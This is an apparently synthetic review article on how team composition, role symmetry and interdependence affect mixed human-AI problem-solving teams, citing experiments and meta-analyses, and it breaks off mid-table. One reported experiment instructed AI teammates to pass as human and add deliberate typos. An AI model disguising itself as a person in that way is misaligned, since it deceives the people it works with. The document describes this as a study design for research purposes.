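# Team composition, role symmetry and interdependence in collaborative problem-solving tasks for mixed human and AI teams

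## What is a collaborative problem-solving task, and which features of the team can it set?

In collaborative problem solving, two or more team members pool their knowledge, effort and skills to reach a solution that none of them had at the start. Psychologists and education researchers have long studied it in groups of people. Now that computer programs can join such groups, researchers have also begun to study mixed teams, in which at least one human and at least one AI agent work toward a shared goal.

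A mixed team's performance depends on its members' abilities and on how the task sets up the team. Whoever designs the task sets three features of the team, on purpose or not. Team composition is how many humans and how many AIs are on the team. Role symmetry is the degree to which members can do the same things and have the same authority. Interdependence is the degree to which members need one another's actions, information or resources to reach the goal.

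### Collaboration and advice-taking

In 2015, PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds' skills, tested collaborative problem solving for the first time. The OECD's *PISA 2015 Assessment and Analytical Framework* (2017) defines collaboration as at least two agents working on a problem together by building a common understanding of it, splitting the effort, and pooling their knowledge and skills. An agent may be a human or a computer simulation, as long as it can form goals, act, exchange messages and adapt to what happens. A member who ignores requests and does nothing toward the goal is not collaborating.

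PISA chose to have each student work only with computer agents. Graesser, Kuo and Liao (2017), in *Complex Problem Solving in Assessments of Collaborative Problem Solving*, explain that the main reason was that a student's score would mean little if it depended on whether a human partner cooperated. Graesser chaired the expert group behind the test. PISA therefore put students from dozens of countries into mixed teams, but it used the agents to measure the students, not to show which mix of members works best.

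Graesser and colleagues also call interdependency an essential feature of such problems, meaning that no member can solve them alone. This is stricter than the framework's list of design features, where interdependency ranges from low to high. Researchers who want to study the effects of interdependence need the looser view, because they cannot vary a feature that every such problem has by definition.

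Much of the research on humans and AI studies something narrower than collaboration, in which an AI labels an image or flags a suspicious bag and a person accepts or rejects the suggestion. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 54 experimental studies presented as research on human-AI teams. In 18 of them, the human's role was to accept or reject an AI recommendation. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (2025) cites a similar finding by Gomez and colleagues, that simple interaction patterns dominate research on AI-assisted decisions.

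In the simplest version of this set-up, the AI's role ends once it has made its recommendation. It doesn't respond to what the person does next, the two never build a shared understanding of the problem, and the person could usually finish without help. Researchers can learn much more from such experiments about when people trust a machine than about teamwork. The boundary between advising and collaborating is unclear, though, because an AI that answers questions about its suggestion and revises it in response is already close to collaborating.

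### Three changes to one game

The three factors are easiest to see in a tower defence game. *CPS-TaskForge* (Haduong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this genre to generate team tasks. Three players defend a base. Enemies appear at set points on a map and walk along fixed paths toward the base. The players spend a limited, shared budget on towers, first in a planning phase and then during the attack. Suppose there are two types of tower, offence towers that destroy enemies and support towers that slow them down.

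In a team of three humans (HHH), an AI agent can take over one human's position with the same towers, budget and chat window. The team is then HHA, and only its composition has changed. Replacing a second human gives HAA. Most of the literature has used smaller teams than these, and Hughes and Habli found that one human with one AI was by far the most common arrangement. In studies with larger teams, either several humans worked with a single AI or one human worked with several AIs.

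The same three humans can play the same map with different roles, depending on which towers each player can build. In one version, every player can build everything. In another, the roles are asymmetrical because two players can build only support towers and the third has all the offence towers. Authority can also make roles asymmetrical, for instance if one player has to approve every purchase.

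The third change affects only the enemies. The players and their towers stay the same, with one player holding all the offence towers. If the enemies are slow, the offence towers can defend the base alone, so interdependence is optional and the support players may help but aren't needed to win. Interdependence is required if the enemies are so fast that they get past any offence tower unless something slows them, because the team then cannot win the level without working together.

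The PISA framework files these factors in different places. It sorts the design features of a task under four headings: the problem scenario (such as its subject matter), the task characteristics (such as how open the problem is), the medium (such as how hard it is to communicate) and the team composition. Group size and symmetry of roles come under team composition. So does symmetry of status, which the OECD treats separately; in the test itself all members had equal status but different roles, since in some cultures people hesitate to question a superior. Interdependency comes under task characteristics. (The framework's table prints the same entry again under medium, which looks like a slip.)

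There is no entry for the share of humans and AIs. Haduong and colleagues add one in their own checklist, and they move interdependence to team composition. Either placement is defensible, because interdependence depends on features of both the level and the team. For example, fast enemies make support towers indispensable, but no single player is indispensable if everybody can build them.

### Patterns of dependence and kinds of role

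A task can be described by how work passes between team members, as well as by how much they need each other. Hughes and Habli use four patterns from *Task Types And Team-Level Attributes* (Wildman, Thayer and colleagues, 2012), which synthesizes older classifications.

| Pattern | How the work passes between members | Example in the tower game |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Each contributes separately, without interacting | Each player guards one path, and the game adds up the scores |
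| Sequential | One must act before the next can | One player scouts the enemy's route, then another places towers |
| Reciprocal | Two members at a time go back and forth | The offence player asks for a slowing tower, sees where it lands, moves a gun and asks again |
| Intensive | All members work on the problem together | All three argue out a single layout in the chat |

Experimenters can set these patterns directly. *Complex Interdependence in Task-Performing Groups* (Saavedra, Earley and Van Dyne, 1993) varied all four across work groups and combined them with different goals and kinds of feedback. It calls the last pattern "team". An accept-or-reject study is closest to the sequential pattern, with the AI always going first.

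The pattern does not determine how much members need each other. Three players who each guard a path never have to talk, yet if one breach is enough to lose the base, each depends entirely on the other two. A team can also discuss every tower at length on a level that any one member could have won alone. A study that reports "high interdependence" therefore needs to specify whether it means how much members interact or how much they need each other.

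Roles come in two classic structures. In a functional structure, members hold specialised jobs that they cannot swap. In a divisional structure, each member handles one part of the task but could handle any of the others. In a functional tower team, one player builds every offence tower on the map and another builds every support tower. In a divisional team, each player has one path and the full set of towers. The structure is divisional if players could trade places, even when they are doing different things at a given moment.

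That test is harder to apply to a team with an AI member. PISA measures role symmetry by the range of actions open to each member, so an AI with the same towers as its human teammates has a symmetrical role. Hughes and Habli instead ask whether members can do each other's jobs. An AI that can place towers but cannot follow the chat could not take over from the human who coordinates the defence, so by their test the team is functional even though every member has the same actions available.

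Role structure also tends to affect how much team members depend on each other. Jundt, Ilgen and colleagues (2004), in *The Impact of Hybrid Team Structures on Performance and Adaptation*, explain that functional roles are narrow and force members to coordinate, while divisional roles are broad and leave them freer to act alone. They treat centralisation, or whether one leader makes the decisions, as a separate feature.

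Which structure works better depends on the task. Jundt and colleagues cite 2002 experiments by Hollenbeck and colleagues in which functional teams did better when threats were predictable and divisional teams did better when threats were random. They also cite work by Moon and colleagues on teams that changed structure partway through. These teams found it easier to go from functional to divisional than the reverse, because they kept the habits they had first learned, whether coordinating or working independently. This matters for experimental design because a team that plays both versions of a task brings habits from the first into the second.

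### Process loss and the choice of baseline

Teams often do worse than their members' abilities would allow. In 1972, the psychologist Ivan Steiner wrote that a team's actual productivity equals its potential productivity minus process loss. *The case of process loss in a variety of tasks* restates this formula. Later researchers added a term for process gains, because members sometimes motivate each other.

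The formula requires a figure for the team's potential. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, derive it from how the same people perform when they work separately, and the calculation depends on the task. If the team's score is the sum of individual scores, its potential is the sum of what the members score alone. If the team has to pick one member's proposal, its potential is that of its best member. If everyone has to succeed, as when each player guards a path and one breach loses the game, its potential is that of its weakest member.

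Suppose a team of three must choose one answer to a puzzle, and each member has a 50% chance of solving it alone. If their attempts are independent, the team's potential, meaning the chance that at least one member succeeds, is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If real teams of three solve only 70% of such puzzles, the process loss is 17.5 percentage points. A fourth member would raise the potential only to about 94%.

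Some of the loss comes from poor coordination, and authority can contribute to it. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a 1954 study by Torrance of three-man US Air Force crews solving a problem. Crews failed to adopt the right answer in one case out of ten when the pilot, who had the highest status, already knew it, and in a third of cases when the gunner, who had the lowest, knew it.

Process loss measures how far a team fell short of what it could have done. Most experiments on mixed teams use a simpler baseline, which is an all-human team, a person alone, an AI alone, or the best of these. The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion, as the following invented scores for the tower game, out of 100, illustrate.

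| Who plays | Score |
|---|---|
| One human running all three positions | 50 |
| Three humans (HHH) | 60 |
| Two humans and an AI (HHA) | 70 |
| One AI running all three positions | 80 |

A researcher who ran only the two team conditions would correctly report that replacing a human with an AI raises the score by 10 points. But the mixed team scores 10 points less than the AI does alone, so anyone who cared only about saving the base would use the AI alone. If the team could have adopted the AI's plan, its potential was at least 80, so its score of 70 is a process loss of at least 10 points even though it improves on the all-human team's score.

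*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls the outcome augmentation when AI assistance improves on the human alone, and complementarity when the combination beats both the human alone and the AI alone. Others call the second result synergy. For example, the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups combining human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI systems alone, because humans and AI make different kinds of error.

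Solo baselines don't help when a task is so interdependent that it requires joint work, because a person or an AI working alone scores zero by design and beating zero proves nothing. The researcher must then either let one player run all the positions, as in the table, or compare whole teams with each other.

### What the meta-analyses found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, was for a time the main evidence on baselines. Combinations of humans and AI did better than humans alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples.

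According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), human-AI combinations lost ground on decisions but gained on creating content. They tended to beat both the humans and the AI working alone when the humans were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. These results are now mainly of historical interest because, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out, the experiments mostly tested classifier-style systems that predate frontier language models.

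The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search and screen the literature and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Combinations of humans and AI again performed better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of human or AI alone (g = −0.35). Newer AI has not eliminated this shortfall, at least in published experiments. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, many of the models in it are probably well behind those in use by late 2026.

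The second figure is also based on much less data than the first. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, come with a score for the AI alone. The rest can't show whether the humans added anything to what the AI would have done. Excluding the outlying experiments shrinks the shortfall to −0.20, and results vary widely between experiments.

Human-AI combinations did better against both baselines when the human and AI divided the work, for instance by taking different subtasks. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead to follow up, because experiments with a division of labour may also differ from the rest in other ways. Dividing the work also changes roles and interdependence at the same time, so the association cannot show which of them helped. Neither meta-analysis provides much evidence about replacing a human teammate with an AI, because both require a comparison with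 a human working alone, and an HHA team that beats one person may still do worse than three humans.

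## What happens when an AI takes a human teammate's place?

The simplest way to study team composition is to keep the team size fixed and replace humans with AIs one at a time, going from three humans (HHH) to two humans and one AI (HHA) to one human and two AIs (HAA). If the task, roles and rules stay the same, any difference in the result should come from the replacement. But each replacement also changes who is working with whom.

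### Counting the pairs

A team of three contains three pairs of teammates, and each swap changes what kind of pairs they are.

| Team | Human pairs | Mixed pairs | AI pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| HHA | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| HAA | 0 | 2 | 1 |

A team of *h* humans and *a* AIs has *h*(*h* − 1)/2 human pairs, *h* × *a* mixed pairs and *a*(*a* − 1)/2 AI pairs.

Going from HHH to HHA replaces two human pairs with two human-AI pairs. Going from HHA to HAA replaces the only remaining human pair with a pair of AIs, and the number of human-AI pairs stays at two. So if HAA teams do worse than HHA teams, that doesn't show that more contact between humans and AIs is harmful. The remaining human may have missed having another person to talk to, or the two AIs may have reinforced each other's mistakes.

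A human has no AI teammates in HHH, one in HHA and two in HAA. Individual experiences, such as feeling comfortable speaking up, could therefore change by the same amount each time an AI replaces a human. Outcomes that depend on humans talking to each other should change most at the first replacement, which removes two of the three human pairs.

### Early experiments and three explanations

Researchers studied the effects of replacing human teammates with AI well before AI could hold a normal conversation, and their results differed. *Who/What Is My Teammate?* (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021) compared all-human teams of three, teams in which AI replaced one or two of the humans, and all-AI teams in a simulated emergency-response task. All-human teams scored lowest and all-AI teams highest, yet people in the all-human teams reported the strongest sense of thinking as a team. *Super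 Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2023) replaced a human player with an automated one in a cooperative video game and found that teams performed worse and had more coordination failures.

In *Adaptation Through Communication* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2024), teams designed drones and planned their use. Some teams had five humans, and others had three humans and two AIs. The researchers changed the requirements partway through. After the change, the mixed teams performed about as well as the all-human teams but had more trouble communicating and coordinating.

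All three experiments used agents built for one particular task, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. But their results conflict, which raises a question that also applies to newer AI: which aspect of the replacement changes the result?

Replacing a human teammate with an AI may change how a team works for three reasons. The AI may be better or worse at the task than the human it replaced. It may also differ in how much it talks, how quickly it acts and how politely it disagrees. Finally, a player who thinks a teammate is a machine may give it more orders or trust it less, even if it plays exactly as a human would.

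The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A better model might fix a lack of skill, and a different prompt might fix bad manners, but neither would necessarily change what people believe. Most experiments vary at least two of these three factors at once.

### The AI's manner and the number of AIs

The evidence is strongest for behaviour, because one experiment varied it directly. *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared HHH, HHA and HAA teams, using AI teammates based on language models. The analysis covered 905 participants in 572 teams, recruited online in August and September 2025.

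Each participant did a task alone, discussed it with two teammates for ten minutes in a text chat, and then did it alone again. Some teams ranked twelve items from a plane wreck by how useful they would be for surviving in the snow. Others debated whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians. The rest invented a film plot about artificial general intelligence.

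The researchers didn't tell participants that a teammate might be an AI. Everyone in the chat was named Kevin, Stuart or Bob, and the researchers instructed the AIs to pass as human and make occasional spelling mistakes. Each AI checked the chat about every 25 seconds and had a 50% chance of posting a message each time.

Each AI was either supportive or contrarian. Supportive AIs praised ideas, asked for other people's views and worked toward agreement. Contrarian AIs challenged ideas and resisted consensus. HHA teams had one AI of either kind, while HAA teams had two supportive AIs, two contrarian AIs or one of each.

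After the chat, participants rated their team's psychological safety, meaning how safe it felt to speak up and take risks. Two trained raters, who didn't know which teams included AIs, scored the quality of each discussion. The table shows how many standard deviations each kind of team scored above or below all-human teams on the same task, calculated from the published averages.

| Team | Safety: film | Safety: car | Safety: survival | Discussion: film | Discussion: car | Discussion: survival |
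|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHA, supportive | +0.15 | +0.35 | 0.00 | +0.59 | +0.66 | +0.73 |
| HHA, contrarian | −0.67 | −0.07 | −0.31 | −0.86 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| HAA, both supportive | −0.20 | +0.38 | +0.08 | +0.64 | +0.24 | +0.50 |
| HAA, both contrarian | −0.88 | −0.58 | −0.60 | −0.75 | −0.72 | −0.33 |
| HAA, one of each | +0.05 | −0.17 | −0.44 | +0.13 | −0.23 | +0.18 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that contrarian AIs consistently undermined safety and discussion quality in mixed teams, but their table supports a narrower claim. The effects they highlight for a single contrarian AI, −0.67 for safety and −0.86 for discussion quality, apply only to the film task, the reference task in their statistical model. In the car task, one contrarian AI made hardly any difference to either outcome. One supportive AI improved discussion quality much more consistently, by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard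 deviations in every task.

Part of that benefit may come from how it was measured, though. The raters scored the whole chat, including the AI's messages, and their scoring guide gave higher scores when members asked questions and built on each other's ideas. The supportive AIs had instructions to do much the same. So a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the humans discussed the problem better.

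The participants' own answers are a better guide to whether the chat helped them. In the film and car tasks, people in mixed teams did not reliably improve more than people in all-human teams. In the survival task, people improved more than those in all-human teams if they worked with one contrarian AI (by 0.85 standard deviations) or two supportive AIs (by about 0.6). People in the other three kinds of mixed team also improved more, by 0.4 to 0.5, but those differences weren't reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

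The AI's skill may explain this result better than its manner does. The survival task is a classic training exercise with a published expert ranking, which may well have been in the language model's training data. An AI that could reproduce the ranking could help its teammates whether or not it was friendly.

Each kind of HAA team had only 29 or 30 participants per task, which limits how well the data can separate the effect of the number of AIs from the effect of their manner. With two groups of 30, the margin of error on the difference between them is about half a standard deviation in either direction, so only large effects would stand out.

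Whether the AIs were supportive or contrarian had a large effect on discussion quality. Averaged over the three tasks, quality was 1.0 standard deviation higher with one supportive AI than with one contrarian AI, and 1.1 higher with two supportive AIs than with two contrarian ones. HAA teams with one AI of each kind scored between the all-supportive and all-contrarian HAA teams in every task. The number of AIs can't explain these differences among HAA teams, because they all had two.

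The effect of the number of AIs is much less clear. Discussion quality averaged 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations lower with two AIs of the same manner than with one, a difference that could easily be chance. In the survival task, compared with one AI of the same kind, people improved less with two contrarian AIs and more with two supportive ones, but neither difference was reliable.

In all three tasks, psychological safety was lower with two contrarian AIs than with one, by 0.34 standard deviations on average (the rough 95% interval, calculated from the published standard errors, is about 0.03 to 0.65). This is the best hint that the number of contrarian AIs matters, but it is suggestive at best, since the experiment wasn't designed around this comparison. Even if the difference is real, its cause is unclear. The second contrarian AI may have made things worse, or the participant may have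 missed having a human ally.

Even with a larger sample, the experiment couldn't show what adding an AI does by itself, because no team had an AI with a neutral manner. The contrarian AI had instructions to challenge suggestions, which a good teammate might do, but also to be blunt, mildly dismissive and sometimes annoyed. Its rudeness, rather than its disagreement, may have made people feel less safe.

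Yan and colleagues checked whether the AIs' wording explained the effects. Contrarian AIs used less positive language, which explained part of the drop in discussion quality, but wording explained little of the drop in safety. The researchers suggest that turn-taking or timing may have contributed, but they didn't test this.

### What the AI is good at

A replacement can also help with one part of a task and hurt another. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, studied this in teams of two. In October 2024, 2,310 people completed a 40-minute task creating ads for a think tank's annual report. Each worked with either another person or an AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The analysis excludes people whose human partner dropped out, which leaves 2,234.

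The partners shared a chat and a workspace where both could edit text, choose images and generate new ones. People with an AI partner each submitted roughly six ads, 50% more than the four submitted by each person with a human partner. But both people in a human pair submitted ads, so the pair produced nearly eight in total. Replacing a person with an AI therefore raised output per person and lowered output per team. Which measure matters more depends on whether the replaced person could do other work instead.

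The mixed teams' ads scored 0.33 points higher for text on a seven-point scale, but 0.13 points lower for images. They were also more similar to one another. Ju and Aral then ran a sample of about 2,000 ads on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times. Overall, ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well.

The split between text and images fits the skill explanation. GPT-4o was good at writing copy, and Ju and Aral suggest that it was poor at judging which images would appeal to people. In the mixed teams, people who left more of the writing to the AI had better text but not reliably better images. The image result may not hold for newer models.

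It's harder to say how much the AI contributed to the extra output. The AI could do everything a human partner could except submit an ad. In human pairs, both partners had to confirm each submission, while a person with an AI partner could decide alone. Replacing the human therefore also changed who had authority, and some of the extra speed may have come from not needing a partner's approval.

There was also no group of people working alone, so participants might have produced just as many ads without a partner. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, did include people who worked alone. On real product-development problems, individuals with AI matched the performance of two-person teams without it. This suggests that AI can sometimes stand in for a second person, at least on that kind of work.

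An AI can also be useful because its skills differ from those of its human teammates, even if it is worse overall. Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, tested this with a word-guessing game. Players tried to find a hidden word, and each guess earned a score based on how close its meaning was to that word's. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses. In most versions, a different player took each round and started from the best guess so far.

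People played every round in some games, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played every round in others. In the mixed games, each round was randomly assigned to a person or an AI, so people and AIs each played about half the rounds. The players didn't know that AIs might be involved.

The mixed games had the highest average score, at 88 on a scale where the hidden word itself would score about 202. The AI-only games had the lowest, at 65, and the all-human games were in between. The AI seems to have been too cautious. In the AI-only games, it searched close to the previous best guess in 99% of rounds, even when that guess was poor. People were more willing to try something completely different when the previous guess wasn't promising.

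People scored about the same in mixed games as in all-human games, but AIs did much better in mixed games than in all-AI games. So the mixed games' advantage must have come mostly from the AIs' rounds, with people giving them better starting points.

Some of this benefit came from combining different kinds of players. When Li and colleagues mixed Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the average score was 73, compared with 65 and 64 for the two models separately. This was still well below the 88 of the mixed human-AI games.

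The advantage over all-human games was in the average score across all ten rounds, but the all-human games had caught up by the last two. If only the final answer matters, replacing half of the people brought little benefit beyond speed. The players also took turns and never discussed anything, so the result may not carry over to teams that work together at the same time.

### Several copies of the same AI

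Human teammates usually think differently from one another, but AI teammates often run on the same model, so replacing several people with AIs can make a group less varied than its size suggests. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, September 2026) shows how much this lack of variety can matter.

Their task was a coordination game rather than collaborative problem solving, since the players had no joint solution to work out and couldn't talk to one another. In each of 40 rounds, 20 players acting as commuters chose between two identical roads, and a road became slower as more of them used it. Each human earned a larger bonus for a shorter average trip. The study is still relevant because the researchers replaced 5, 10 or 15 of the 20 people with AI agents based on GPT-5.4 mini. They ran eight groups at each of these three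 levels, with 240 people in total.

Before each round, all players saw a message that named the road that had been less crowded the previous day and warned that many drivers might switch to it. Nearly all the AIs avoided that road, round after round. When 15 of the players were AIs, all 15 chose the same road in 80% of the rounds analysed. People increasingly took the other road.

| AIs in 20 seats | Average trip, humans (min) | Average trip, AIs (min) | Average trip, everyone (min) |
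|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 | – | 61.8 |
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |
| 20 | – | 96 | 96 |

Replacing five or even ten people with AIs made almost no difference to the group's average, partly because the remaining people adapted. In all-human groups, people chose the recommended road about half the time. When there were 15 AIs, the remaining people chose it 91% of the time. There was also a growing gap between humans and AIs that the average didn't show. If the AIs had been driving for clients, those clients would have had much longer trips than the people who drove themselves.

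A group with 5 AIs and a group with 15 both have 75 mixed pairs, yet their results were very different. The number of AI pairs rises from 10 to 105, which fits the idea that many AIs making the same choice caused the trouble. However, the number of human pairs also falls from 105 to 10.

People weren't assigned to groups fully at random. The researchers filled the rooms with the most human seats first, so people who arrived early were more likely to end up with fewer AIs. If early and late arrivals played differently, that could explain some of the differences between the rows, but it can't easily explain why AIs did so much worse than people in the same room. The all-human and all-AI groups come from separate runs, so those two rows are less directly comparable with the rest.

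The size of the effect also depends on the model and its settings. The AIs in the mixed groups answered without reasoning first. In separate runs with 50 AIs and no people, the same model's trips averaged 70 to 75 minutes when it could reason before choosing and about 92 minutes when it couldn't. The mixed-group results therefore apply to one configuration of one model, and a different model or configuration might have shared the roads better.

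### What people believe about their teammate

The evidence is weakest for the explanation that people act differently because they believe a teammate is an AI. Participants in Yan and colleagues' study could barely tell AIs and humans apart, labelling 31% of their AI teammates and 28% of their human teammates as AIs. The difference between supportive and contrarian AIs is therefore unlikely to come from people recognising AIs and treating them differently. The main results also held after accounting for how well each participant could spot AIs.

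Ju and Aral also kept the partner's identity hidden until after the task, but 94.5% of people with an AI partner identified it correctly, compared with 57.6% of those with a human partner. People rated their agreement that their partner was an AI from 1 to 7, and the analysis counted a neutral 4 as believing it was. This overstates how well people recognised AIs and understates how well they recognised humans.

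Even so, the results differ sharply from those of Yan and colleagues. One likely reason is that their AIs only chatted, with instructions to sound human, while Ju and Aral's agent also edited the ads and tended to insert whole chunks of text at once. An AI may be harder to disguise when it does more of the work.

People who recognised that their partner was an AI sent more messages than those who didn't, a larger share of their messages were about the task, and they left more of the writing to the AI. Ju and Aral point out that people who are comfortable with AI may be better both at spotting it and at working with it, so recognising the AI may not have caused these differences. The comparison is also uncertain because only about 70 people failed to recognise the AI.

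Ezaki and colleagues instead told people in the mixed groups that some players were AIs, but not how many. Afterwards, people in groups that were 25%, 50% and 75% AI guessed that the shares were 63%, 67% and 69%, respectively. They had still adapted well to the AIs' choices, perhaps just by noticing which road was usually faster.

None of these three studies measured the effect of believing a partner is an AI separately from the effect of actually having an AI partner. To do that, researchers would have to vary what participants are told independently of whether their partner is a human or an AI, for instance by telling some participants that their human partner is an AI.

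## Does adding another teammate help?

Adding a teammate, unlike replacing a human with an AI, makes the team larger. The new member brings knowledge and can share the work, but everyone else has one more teammate to coordinate with. In most studies so far, larger teams have done no better than smaller ones, but hardly any of those studies put live people in mixed teams of different sizes.

### Gains, costs and pairs

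A team of *n* members has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, because each member has *n* − 1 teammates and *n*(*n* − 1) counts every pair twice. The table compares the number of pairs with the potential of a team solving the puzzle described earlier, where each member has an independent 50% chance of finding the answer and one success is enough.

| Members | Team's potential | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
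| 2 | 75% | 1 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 3 |
| 4 | 93.8% | 6 |
| 6 | 98.4% | 15 |

Going from three members to six raises the team's potential by about 11 percentage points and multiplies the number of pairs by five. On this kind of task, each new member adds less than the one before and takes more effort to coordinate with. Adding members looks more worthwhile when the team's score is the sum of what its members produce, since a sixth member can then add as much as the first.

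Both columns show upper limits. If six people work together but five of them deal only with a coordinator, the team has five working links instead of 15. The potential is lower than the table shows if members tend to make the same mistakes. For example, a second copy of the same AI may add very little.

Adding one member to a mixed team also changes the ratio of humans to AIs. A team of one human and one AI (HA) can grow into HHA, which adds a human pair and a mixed pair, or HAA, which adds a mixed pair and an AI pair. If HHA does better than HA, the reason could be the larger team or the higher share of humans. Going from HA to HHAA would keep the share the same, but it would also increase the number of pairs from one to six.

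### One AI with simulated colleagues

The most detailed test of adding teammates used simulated humans. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) had an AI agent analyse archaeological data alone, with one simulated human, or with two. The same language model, DeepSeek V3.2, played every team member.

Each of the 38 tasks asked a question about a set of data files, such as in which century copper first peaked. The team could run code, exchange messages and edit a shared answer. One simulated human had instructions to focus on the data, including which variables and filters to use. The other had instructions to focus on what the question meant and whether the evidence supported the answer.

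The researchers also varied how the teams organised their work. Some teams had no set structure. Others first wrote a shared record of who knew what, who was responsible for what, and what evidence the answer would need. They then agreed which actions required approval and who would give it. Two further versions tested these parts separately, one with only the shared record and one with only approvals, which the researchers assigned in advance. Each of the 13 resulting versions of the team attempted every task three times, for a total of 1,482 sessions.

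Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1. The table gives the average scores, with standard errors in brackets. A standard error indicates how much an average would typically vary from one sample of tasks to another.

| Team | No structure | Record only | Preassigned approvals only | Record and agreed approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.71 (0.05) | – | – | – |
| AI + data specialist | 0.69 (0.06) | 0.73 (0.05) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.72 (0.05) |
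| AI + researcher | 0.68 (0.07) | 0.64 (0.05) | 0.71 (0.05) | 0.73 (0.06) |
| AI + both | 0.63 (0.06) | 0.69 (0.06) | 0.64 (0.06) | 0.76 (0.05) |

Without structure, the average fell from 0.71 to 0.63 as the team grew. With the shared record and agreed approvals, it rose slightly with each added member. Kotalwar and colleagues interpret the fall as process loss and conclude that coordination determines whether a team can use its members' abilities.

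The gaps are small compared with the standard errors, though. If the averages are independent, the drop of 0.08 has a standard error of about 0.08, so the true effect could plausibly range from a gain of 0.07 to a drop of 0.23. The 0.13 difference between the three-member teams with and without structure is more convincing, but its rough 95% interval still runs from −0.02 to 0.28. The best team beat the AI alone by only 0.05, with a standard error of 0.07.

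These intervals may be too wide, because every version attempted the same 38 tasks. Comparing the versions task by task would remove the variation due to task difficulty. Kotalwar and colleagues report only each version's average, so their pattern is a reasonable hypothesis rather than an established result.

Records of individual sessions suggest how a larger team can waste good advice. In the copper task, the data specialist in an unstructured team asked for broader evidence, but the AI didn't have to wait for it. The AI smoothed the data and settled on the 9th century BCE, when the correct answer was the 35th century BCE. In the structured team, the specialist checked the method before the AI edited the answer.

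Three-member teams sent an average of 18 messages per session with that structure and six without it, while the number of other actions hardly changed. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from spending longer on planning. An AI working alone might have benefited just as much from first listing the evidence it needed and then checking its own answer, but the experiment did not test this.

A more basic problem is that the simulated humans could hardly know anything the AI didn't, because they ran on the same model and differed only in their instructions. A real archaeologist might recognise a term that the AI had misunderstood, but this set-up largely leaves out such gains. It therefore tests the drawbacks of extra members better than the benefits. Kotalwar and colleagues cite earlier work in which simulated collaborators reproduced key patterns in real people's behaviour, but warn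 that simulations may understate how much people differ.

### How evenly members take the initiative

Kotalwar and colleagues also measured whether one member was driving the work. A language model identified the moments when someone took the initiative, and the researchers calculated each member's share of them. They summarised the shares with normalised initiative entropy:

*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ log *p*ₙ) / log *n*

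Here *p*₁ is the first member's share, *p*₂ the second's, and so on. The result is 0 if one member takes all the initiative and 1 if everyone takes an equal share.

Suppose the shares in a team of three are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the first member contributes 0.8 × 0.223 = 0.179 to the sum, and each of the others contributes 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.230. The total is 0.639. Dividing by log 3 (1.099) gives about 0.58.

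That is close to the average of 0.54 for three-member teams without structure. With the shared record and agreed approvals, the average was 0.85, roughly what shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 would produce. The structure therefore seems to have made the simulated humans much more active in steering the work.

Dividing entropy by log *n* gives teams of every size the same maximum, but it doesn't make the scores fully comparable. If one member takes 80% of the initiative, the normalized entropy is 0.72 in a team of two and 0.58 in a team of three where the others split the rest equally. A researcher who compared only these scores might conclude that the leader was more dominant in the larger team, even though the leader's share was the same.

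A more even split isn't necessarily better, either. When the AI worked with the simulated researcher, adding the shared record alone raised the entropy from 0.37 to 0.69, but the average score fell from 0.68 to 0.64. When the AI worked with the data specialist and approvals were preassigned, the team had the lowest entropy of any, 0.25, and the second-highest score, 0.74.

### Three members or six?

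*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 74 human teams of three with 40 human teams of six, and separately compared three and six agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. None of the teams included both people and AI.

The teams tackled problems such as reducing plastic waste or coping with a pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry". Human teams had up to 12 minutes to agree on one idea for each problem. GPT-4.1 then rewrote all the ideas in the same style so that the five human judges couldn't easily tell which came from people. The judges rated each idea's novelty and usefulness. The researchers rescaled both ratings from 0 to 1 and multiplied them to get a creativity score.

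| Team | Novelty | Usefulness | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people | 0.320 | 0.553 | 0.155 |
| 6 people | 0.287 | 0.600 | 0.142 |
| 3 GPT-4.1 agents | 0.479 | 0.606 | 0.280 |
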